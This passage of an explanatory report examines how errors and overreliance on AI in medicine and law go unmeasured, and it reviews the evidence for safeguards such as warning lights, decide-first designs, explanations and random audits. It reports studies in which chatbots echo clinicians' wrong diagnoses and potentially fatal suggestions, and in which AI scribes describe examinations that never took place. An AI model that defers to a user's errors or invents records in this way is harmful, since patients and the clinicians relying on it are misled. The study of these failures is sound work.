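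Published evidence on breast screening has the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found that screening with AI detected as many cancers as conventional screening. According to its bias assessment, only seven of the studies checked a cancer registry for women with negative results, but elsewhere the paper reports that 11 studies included interval cancers, so the exact number is unclear. Without follow-up, a study overstates sensitivity because it doesn't count cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. It can also underrate the AI, because a real cancer that the AI flagged and two radiologists cleared counts as a false alarm.

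Even a formal margin of error can leave out the cases that software accepts without human review. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tests a method for estimating dollar totals from administrative texts. Software accepts some machine labels unread, and people read a sample of the remaining texts. The margin of error covers only those remaining texts. In three of 30 test splits under the looser acceptance rule, the software accepted every label, so people had nothing to read and the margin of error was zero.

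In litigation, lawyers can check for missed documents with an elusion test, which samples the documents that nobody read. Other legal work often has no equivalent. Suppose a company is buying a competitor, and its lawyers use AI to search 5,000 contracts for clauses that let customers leave after the sale. They read only the 200 contracts the AI flags. If the AI misses a clause, the buyer may not find out until a customer uses it to leave.

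### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In breast screening, it can take years to learn whether a cleared scan was really normal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women in the UK for up to 39 months, because screenings there are normally three years apart. The researchers also found that local databases could be missing interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate. A hospital that used only its local database could have undercounted its missed cancers even after waiting three years.

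A late diagnosis also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the screening images of 46 women who had later developed cancer. They judged that screening had missed eight of the cancers (17%), that 19 (41%) had shown only slight signs, and that the other 19 had not been visible. The radiologists knew that every woman had developed cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see, so even the eight may include some that a careful reader could reasonably have overlooked.

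Hospitals tend to measure what they can count quickly. A colonoscopy center knows within days how many growths its doctors have found. But according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it.

Errors in legal work may never lead to an outcome that reveals them. If a lawyer wrongly tells a client that they have no claim, the client will probably not sue, so no court will test the advice. Clients who sue and lose will seldom learn that the brief left out a court decision that could have changed the result.

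### When outcomes contradict the AI

People don't always learn from feedback, even when it is prompt. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the treatment and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

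| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "High" patients who got the treatment | 89% | 78% |
| "Low" patients who got the treatment | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

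In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the false labels look true. They treated more of the "high" patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low" ones. To notice that the labels were false, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate of 70%. The physicians also left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the treatment.

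The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did. The physicians still rated the useless treatment highly, and about 20 points higher for the "high" group. Some may have misunderstood the question and rated the share of treated patients who recovered, since the rating of 67.6 is close to the 70% recovery rate. That could explain why they overrated the treatment, but not why their ratings differed between the two groups.

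These results don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular, because no group saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. Members of the public behaved much the same in an earlier study that did not attribute its labels to AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting an established classification is often sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. In practice, doctors would have the patient's history and could order tests, but they would see outcomes later, less completely and mixed in with many other cases.

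A law firm could create the same pattern. If software labels some claims strong and others weak, and lawyers spend more hours on the ones labeled strong, they will probably win more of them even if the labels are worthless.

### Agreement that looks like accuracy

Because outcome data are so hard to get, organizations may instead measure how often professionals agree with the AI. As the first section explained, this measure can hide overreliance. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time.

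| Reviewer | Agrees with the AI | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 90% |
| Ignores the AI and is right 90% of the time | 82% | 90% |
| Catches every AI error and keeps every right answer | 90% | 100% |

By this measure, the perfect reviewer looks worse than the one who accepts everything. The figures in the second row hold only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If both tend to make mistakes on the same cases, they will agree more often, and on more wrong answers.

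Physicians can also agree with a wrong AI suggestion without having deferred to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI produced suggestions during every consultation, but only some physicians could see them. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who could not. Much of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. A clinic that looked only at physicians who saw the suggestions might blame the AI for all 29 mistakes.

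In law, several names on a filing can give the same false reassurance, as the five on the Kansas brief did.

### Missing records

To find out whether AI caused a mistake, an investigator needs to know what the AI displayed and what the professional thought before seeing it. A patient's chart or a court filing may contain only the final decision.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how much a record of final diagnoses alone would miss. Clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their mistakes and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's first diagnosis had already matched the AI's, so the clinician had moved away from correct advice, although the error can look like overreliance. Following wrong advice could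 explain at most the other 13.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, create a further problem because their output becomes the record. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31% contained at least one error that other AI models confirmed in a strict check. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A doctor who reads such a note a year later will assume the examination took place, because only the recording or transcript would show that it didn't.

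The 31% is not a rate for ordinary practice, because no real patients took part and the scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 25%. The figure also depends heavily on the definition of an error. On the same sample of suspected errors, the AI checker confirmed 9% under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one.

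The doctor who signs the note may not catch these errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24%. Some of the difference may be trivial errors that the clinicians sensibly ignored. Investigators may also be unable to tell which software wrote a note, since Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three products.

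Legal records have similar gaps. In Vaquill's count of US court decisions on AI errors, only about a fifth of the entries involving lawyers name the tool. In the Kansas case, the court learned much of what it knew about who had used AI, and why nobody had checked its output, from the lawyers' explanations after the errors were discovered.

### Reference answers that favor the AI

Researchers measure an AI's mistakes by comparing its output with reference answers, or labels, which usually come from experts. If the labels contain the same mistakes as the AI's output, the comparison won't count them. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the experts who write the labels can see its answers. If they accept 30 of its mistakes and are otherwise right, the AI will appear to be 93% accurate instead of 90%. A clinician who gets those 30 cases right will be marked wrong on all of them.

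In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, the experts who set the reference answers could see the AI's output. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the AI's agreement with the experts, but they did not measure by how much.

The experiment by Baltay and colleagues gives some idea of how much labels can matter, although its labels were not made with AI. In it, 51 school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without AI. The X-rays and their labels came from a public collection, and the AI had learned from other images in the same collection. By the collection's labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was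 not statistically significant in the main analysis.

The students also answered before and after seeing the AI's verdict, which shows where the apparent benefit came from.

| Labels used | Images | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | All 50 | 184 | 59 | 4.9 points |
| Collection | 23 the panel found uncertain | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
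| Collection | 27 the panel could classify | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| Panel | 27 the panel could classify | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

Most of the benefit came from images that the panel could not classify. On those, the AI moved students toward the collection's labels, which may or may not have been right. Changing the labels on the 27 clearer images made a much smaller difference, from 2.5 points to 1.5.

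The panel's answers are not clearly better than the collection's. Its three members agreed only weakly before they discussed the images, and they tended to give higher grades than the collection did. The experiment shows that a study's conclusion can depend on whose labels the researchers use, but it doesn't prove that the original labels made the AI look better than it was. Measured overreliance also fell from 15.6% of decisions to 7.8%, partly because the second figure leaves out the uncertain images.

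Lawyers can introduce the same bias when testing document review software if the people labeling the test documents can see the software's scores. The court order in the Chicago price-fixing case avoided this by keeping the expert unaware of how each document had been classified.

### Skill that fades while the AI is on

AI can hide a decline in a professional's own ability, because its help may make up for the loss while it is switched on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced AI to help spot growths. From then on, it was switched on some days and off on others as part of a trial, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced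 with the three months after.

| Colonoscopies | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After the AI arrived, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall was statistically significant, and it remained so after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Managers could easily have overlooked it, because doctors using the AI in the same months found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which looks like a three-point benefit. Managers could see that both rates were lower than before only by comparing them with the earlier figure, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance. A center that used the AI for every patient would have had no unaided rate to examine.

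Budzyń and colleagues point out that in trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI, the doctors in the unaided group may already be performing below their normal level, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

The study was not randomized, so the AI may not have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to see more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that heavier workloads and tiredness could explain the lower rate. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

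The details of the results give further reasons for caution. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which could be chance. It fell most at the two centers where it had started highest, as would happen if those starting rates had been high by chance. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before. On the other hand, the rate fell at all four centers, and the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas on average.

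In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested instead that doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. This shift could be beneficial while the AI works but harmful when it fails. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

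A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
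| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They were also gaining experience over about two years, which could have hidden a loss.

The Norwegian trial measured something different from the Polish study, so it doesn't refute it. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline limited to those. Even a temporary loss would matter to a patient whose doctor normally uses AI but has to work without it on the day it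 fails.

Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

Lawyers have no routine measure like the adenoma detection rate. A firm can see how quickly an associate finishes a research memo with AI, but it would have to assign a similar memo without AI to learn whether the associate could still find the important cases.

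### Who else reads the work

Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for errors in a court filing and the means to find them, and they usually respond within weeks. Overstock's lawyers exposed the errors in the Kansas brief because discrediting it helped their client. Opponents don't always check, as the Mississippi case showed, but Damien Charlotin's database of AI errors exists largely because judges and opponents read filings.

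Most of what lawyers write never reaches a court. A client who asks for legal advice usually can't judge the answer. The other side's lawyers read a draft contract, but they have no duty to protect the drafter's client. If AI leaves out a limit on liability that would have protected that client, they may notice and say nothing. A settlement ends the dispute, so a lawyer who accepted too little because the AI overlooked a strong claim may never find out. The errors on public record therefore come from court work, where mistakes are easiest to discover, and are a poor guide to how common mistakes are elsewhere.

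No opponent checks a clinician's work for errors, but a patient's illness can expose a wrong diagnosis. A missed fracture keeps hurting and a missed infection gets worse, so the patient returns. This exposes errors best in acute conditions, poorly in slow ones such as early cancer, and hardly at all when the error is unnecessary treatment. A patient who takes unneeded antibiotics and then recovers will probably credit the antibiotics, as the physicians in the second experiment by Vinas and colleagues credited a useless drug.

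### What incident databases can capture

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm and malfunctions involving medical devices, which include many AI tools that read scans. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. Individual clinicians can report voluntarily.

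This system works well for failures that people notice at the time, such as software that crashes or puts one patient's result in another patient's file. A tumor that the AI failed to mark is much less likely to lead to a report, because the hospital first has to learn that the patient has cancer, go back to the earlier scan, find out what the AI displayed and decide that it contributed to the mistake. If each of these steps happened half the time, only about 6% of missed tumors would produce a report.

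The manufacturer may also have no malfunction to report. An AI with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten when it works as designed. Overreliance is even harder to describe in a device report, because the software may have performed as expected while the doctor looked less carefully than they would have without it.

The number of reports isn't enough to work out how often a device fails without knowing how many patients it was used on and how many failures nobody reported. If one product has five times as many reports as another, it may be worse, more hospitals may use it, or its users may be better at reporting. The reporting system usually doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, because the FDA doesn't regulate them as medical devices.

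Charlotin's database, the closest legal equivalent, also lacks a denominator, so both collections can show what kinds of mistakes AI makes but not how often it makes them.

### How much a small audit can show

An organization can look for hidden errors by checking a random sample of its accepted cases, but a small sample will often find nothing. In the sorting example where the score ranks cases well, 30 of the 800 accepted cases are wrong, or 3.75%. If a share p of the accepted cases is wrong, the chance that a random audit of n cases contains no errors is approximately

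P(no errors) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30 wrongly accepted cases make up 3.75% of the pool, a random audit of 20 cases has about a 47% chance (0.9625²⁰) of finding none of them.

If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, using the usual 95% upper limit. This limit is the error rate p at which an audit would find no errors only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

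| Cases audited | Chance of finding no errors if 3.75% are wrong | Upper limit after a clean audit (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% | 15% |
| 50 | 15% | 6% |
| 80 | 5% | 3.75% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 1% |

If an audit of 20 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 15%. To support a claim that no more than 1% of accepted cases are wrong, staff would have to check about 300 and find no errors.

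Small audits become more useful when managers combine them. A department that checks 20 cases a month at an error rate of 3.75% can expect to find no errors in five or six months of the year. Someone who looks at each month separately may conclude that each error is a one-off. Over the year, the department would check 240 cases and find about nine errors, enough to show a persistent problem.

In the rule of three, n must be the number of cases in which the error could have occurred. The diabetic eye study included 1,051 patients, but only 25 had disease that the software could miss. It missed none of them, so the rule of three gives a miss rate of up to 12%. The study's slightly stricter calculation put the lowest plausible sensitivity at 86.3%.

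These figures also depend on auditors recognizing every error they see. If they catch 80%, the chance that an audit of 20 cases reports no errors rises from 47% to 54%, and the upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit becomes 3/(0.8n), or about 19% for 20 cases. Auditors may catch fewer errors if they can see the AI's answer or know that a colleague has already accepted it.

Random audits are least practical when errors are rare and serious. In the breast screening example from the first section, four missed cancers were among 9,466 cleared scans. Radiologists would have to reread about 5,000 scans to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four, and they might still miss it.

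## Which safeguards have been tested

An AI error gets through when nobody checks the output or when the person checking doesn't recognize the error. Certifying a cutoff on local cases changes which outputs people check. Withholding doubtful predictions prevents some wrong advice from reaching users, but Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more treatments when predictions were withheld than when they worked without AI. The table lists the other main safeguards.

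| Safeguard | What it is meant to change | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning lights and accuracy notices | Which advice gets a close look | A randomized trial with 72 physicians |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Whether reviewers form their own view | Several experiments, with little effect on final accuracy |
| Explanations | Whether reviewers recognize a mistake | Several experiments, with conflicting results |
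| Random review of accepted cases | Whether anyone sees errors the score ranks as safe | Long use in document review, a proposal in most other work |
| Planted test errors | Whether reviewers stay alert, and whether managers know how many errors they catch | Used in research and airport security, mainly a proposal for AI output |
| Citation checkers | Whether lawyers find invented cases | In use, and effective for that one kind of error |
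| Rewards, duties and liability | How hard reviewers look | Experiments with the public and mock jurors |

### A warning light for doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious clinical errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numeric rating with a colored light. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

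The trial's registration, by Lahore University of Management Sciences, explains how the light gets its color. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the three ratings:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests.
- Orange means that the average is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models gave a rating of 100%.

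GPT-5.1 also wrote the recommendations, so only two of the three ratings are outside opinions. Averaging the ratings can hide a disagreement. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 70% would average 87% and produce an orange light, the same color as three ratings of 99%.

The overall score doesn't show what physicians did when a flawed recommendation had an orange or green light. A hospital would need to know this before buying such a system, because a green light on wrong advice would draw physicians' attention away from the error, just as a misleading confidence score does. Green should be rare under these rules, but chatbots often report their confidence as a round number near the top of the scale, and all three could give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

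The planted errors probably made the light look better than it would in practice. GPT-5.1 has a good chance of flagging an error that researchers inserted, because the recommendation differs from what the model would have written. It may well assign high confidence to its own errors, and models from other companies may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in a clinic. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 400 of the 450 red lights mark real errors. If 5% are wrong, only 40 of the 135 red lights do, and physicians may start to ignore red lights or reject good advice that was wrongly flagged.

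Physicians saw the accuracy notice and the light together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a 14-point gap between doctors with flawed advice and doctors with error-free advice. If the gap was similar in the new trial, the warnings closed about half of it. That would be a useful gain for three extra model ratings per case, but it would leave a substantial problem.

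### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who has to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's must examine the evidence first, a step that doctors tend to skip when they have automation bias. The hospital also gets an unaided baseline for every case, so investigators can later see whether the AI changed the doctor's mind. This takes longer because the doctor must fully assess every case, including the easy ones.

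In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two groups of US physicians using a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis of each written case before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first and could then revise their answers. After analyzing a case, the AI produced a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

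The physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after seeing it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

The AI's high accuracy probably explains this. It scored 87% alone, so physicians could raise their scores just by adopting more of its answers. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects physicians from wrong advice. Among the physicians who answered first, the AI's second opinion raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

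Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. That is plausible, but the earlier trial also had a larger share of physicians who had never used generative AI (32%, compared with 8% in this one).

Physicians spent an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered before the AI and 631 seconds when they answered after it. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

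Two other experiments also found that order made little difference. In the Milan mammography study, radiologists followed wrong recommendations about equally often in either order. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin conditions. Final accuracy did not differ significantly by order in either group.

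Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, because more people deferred to the AI when they saw its answer first. In an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said the effect was particularly strong among physicians who also saw an explanation written by a language model. Among them, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first.

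The measure behind this claim is weak because it counts people as deferential if they answered incorrectly on every image that the AI got wrong, even if their answers differed from the AI's. The physicians were right on only 11.5% of images without AI, and each saw about 2.5 images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI would therefore have about a 74% chance (0.885^2.5) of getting all of those wrong and being counted as deferential.

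People who decide before seeing an AI's advice may also hold on to their own mistakes. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined six studies of more than 300 medical professionals. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI that was usually about 80% accurate, and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points in the pooled results, or two points according to the paper's abstract.

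Cabitza and colleagues also report that professionals relied on the AI appropriately in only 28% of cases, but this figure understates how well they did. When the doctor and the AI are both right, the measure counts a success only if the doctor's confidence rises, so a doctor who was already certain counts as a failure. The studies also had no group that saw the AI first, so they can't show that deciding first made anyone more stubborn.

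### When the AI repeats the clinician's opinion

A chatbot can undermine a decide-first design if it is given the clinician's answer before it produces its own. Everett and colleagues compared 58 of their cases. When the AI answered first, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. When it had already been given the physician's answer, the figure was 48%, despite instructions to analyze the case independently. A physician could easily take such agreement as confirmation from a second opinion.

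In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested eight models, at 21 settings in all, on 61 published hospital cases. Each model analyzed a case alone and then again with a clinician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the AI's list of possible diagnoses became 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it, on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

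The misleading notes also suggested harmful next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Newer models that reason at length seem less influenced by such notes, but even the best ones are still influenced to some degree.

A hospital can avoid much of this by having the AI analyze the case alone and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded one, so that the two opinions are independent. The drawback is that the AI then loses the benefit of good notes. Notes from an expert raised the share of the AI's lists of possible diagnoses that included the correct one by 20.4 percentage points, although part of that gain came from the AI repeating a diagnosis the expert had named.

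Lopez and colleagues also tested ways to make shared notes safer. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models they tried and kept the benefit of expert notes. Another method runs the same case 20 times and keeps only the recommendations that appear in more than half the runs. Across all the models, this cut the rate at which they repeated potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it needs 20 times as much computing.

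### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation should help a reviewer spot a mistake by showing where the reasoning fails, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested three formats of GPT-4 advice on 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, either without AI or with one of the three formats.

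| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Matched the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first one listed | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain is statistically significant. The two percentages in some rows are for cases where the AI's explanation was correct and cases where it was wrong.

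Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation matched wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the full reasoning. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its advice more accurate, and radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept that advice when it was right.

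The formats are hard to compare fairly because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each. A regression that adjusted for this still favored step-by-step reasoning. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list. That subset leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most. The test also included only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format, too few to tell how radiologists would respond to other mistakes.

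Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stopped looking beyond the five listed diagnoses once they saw them. If so, a list encourages omission errors whenever it leaves out the correct diagnosis, even though it seems like a cautious way to present advice.

In a study by Xu and colleagues, explanations mainly made the AI more persuasive to people without medical training. Participants decided whether a mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw.

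| Advice | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy, adding the explanation improves people's overall accuracy when

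4.8a > 6.5(1 − a)

A persuasive explanation can raise average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, but it also makes each AI error more harmful. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the errors are, and a missed melanoma is much more harmful than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians were right on only 11.5% of images before seeing the advice, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same images, which is better evidence that expertise helps. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best when they saw a prediction with no explanation. Their gain was about eight points larger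 than with a written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance.

These experiments suggest that an explanation protects reviewers from overreliance when they can check it against the scan or the court decision, and otherwise persuades them to accept the advice. Explanations can also add a lot of reading for someone with a long list of cases. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the step-by-step advice was three times as long as the short version.

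### Random review and planted errors

Warnings and sorting rules fail when they depend on a misleading score. Random review of accepted cases works however bad the score is, because every accepted case has the same chance of being checked. Lawyers already do this in document review with the elusion test. In most clinical work and legal drafting, random review is still a proposal, supported more by arithmetic than by trials.

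Random review takes staff away from cases that are more likely to be wrong. In the sorting example where the score ranks cases well, staff check the 200 lowest-scoring cases out of 1,000. Suppose they drop 40 of those cases, which contain eight errors, and check 40 randomly chosen cases from the rest instead. The random sample would contain about two errors, and staff would catch about five fewer errors in total.

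Random checks can show managers when the score has stopped working. Over three batches of 1,000 cases, the checks would find about four errors if the score ranked cases well and about ten if it began to rank errors as safe. A single batch would seldom contain enough errors to show the change, so managers have to add up the results across batches.

A hospital or law firm can plant known mistakes in the normal flow of work to measure what share its reviewers catch. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The mammography study by Evans and colleagues showed that this method can work in a clinic, since no radiologist reported noticing that cases had been planted.

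That study measured how many cancers radiologists missed and did not try to reduce the number. It is less certain that planted errors would make reviewers more alert to an AI's mistakes. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in laboratory searches that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterward. Telling radiologists or lawyers immediately when they miss a planted error might help them in the same way.

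Measuring a reviewer's detection rate requires a fairly large number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. A department would have to combine results from several reviewers or many months before drawing conclusions about anyone.

Planted errors can also mislead managers, because crude ones are easy to catch and make reviewers look better than they are. An organization should therefore copy mistakes its AI has actually made, including omissions. Staff may still learn to recognize the tests. Someone also has to remove every planted error before a doctor acts on it or a lawyer files it, so the method is safer with archived cases than with active ones.

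### Citation checkers

A citation checker looks up every case in a brief, so its results don't depend on the AI's confidence or how normal the citation looks. The Free Law Project's tool would have flagged an invented case like the one in the Kansas brief within seconds. No randomized trial is needed to show that a lookup can catch invented cases, but it is less clear how much such tools improve the finished brief.

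In the earlier example of a brief with 40 citations, a lawyer who looked up every citation by hand had time to read nine of the real cases. With a checker, the lawyer could read 12. If those cases were chosen at random, the number of unsupported citations left in the brief would fall only from about 3.1 to 2.7.

A citation checker helps more if the lawyer spends the saved time on the cases that matter most to the argument, but it does harm if the lawyer treats a clean report as proof that the brief is sound. It can also raise false alarms, because no database contains every unpublished or very recent decision.

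Some newer tools use AI to check whether a case supports the sentence that cites it. This could help catch the errors that take longest to find, but the second AI may misread an opinion the same way as the first. A firm could test such a tool by planting misread cases in old briefs and counting how many it flags.

Medical chatbots also cite sources, which doctors can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with a language model, and judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But even though they answered alone first and examined the citations, physicians who had been right gave up the right answer about 35% of the time when the AI was wrong. Every physician judged the sources, so the experiment can't show whether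 they would have done worse without this step.

### Rewards and penalties for the reviewer

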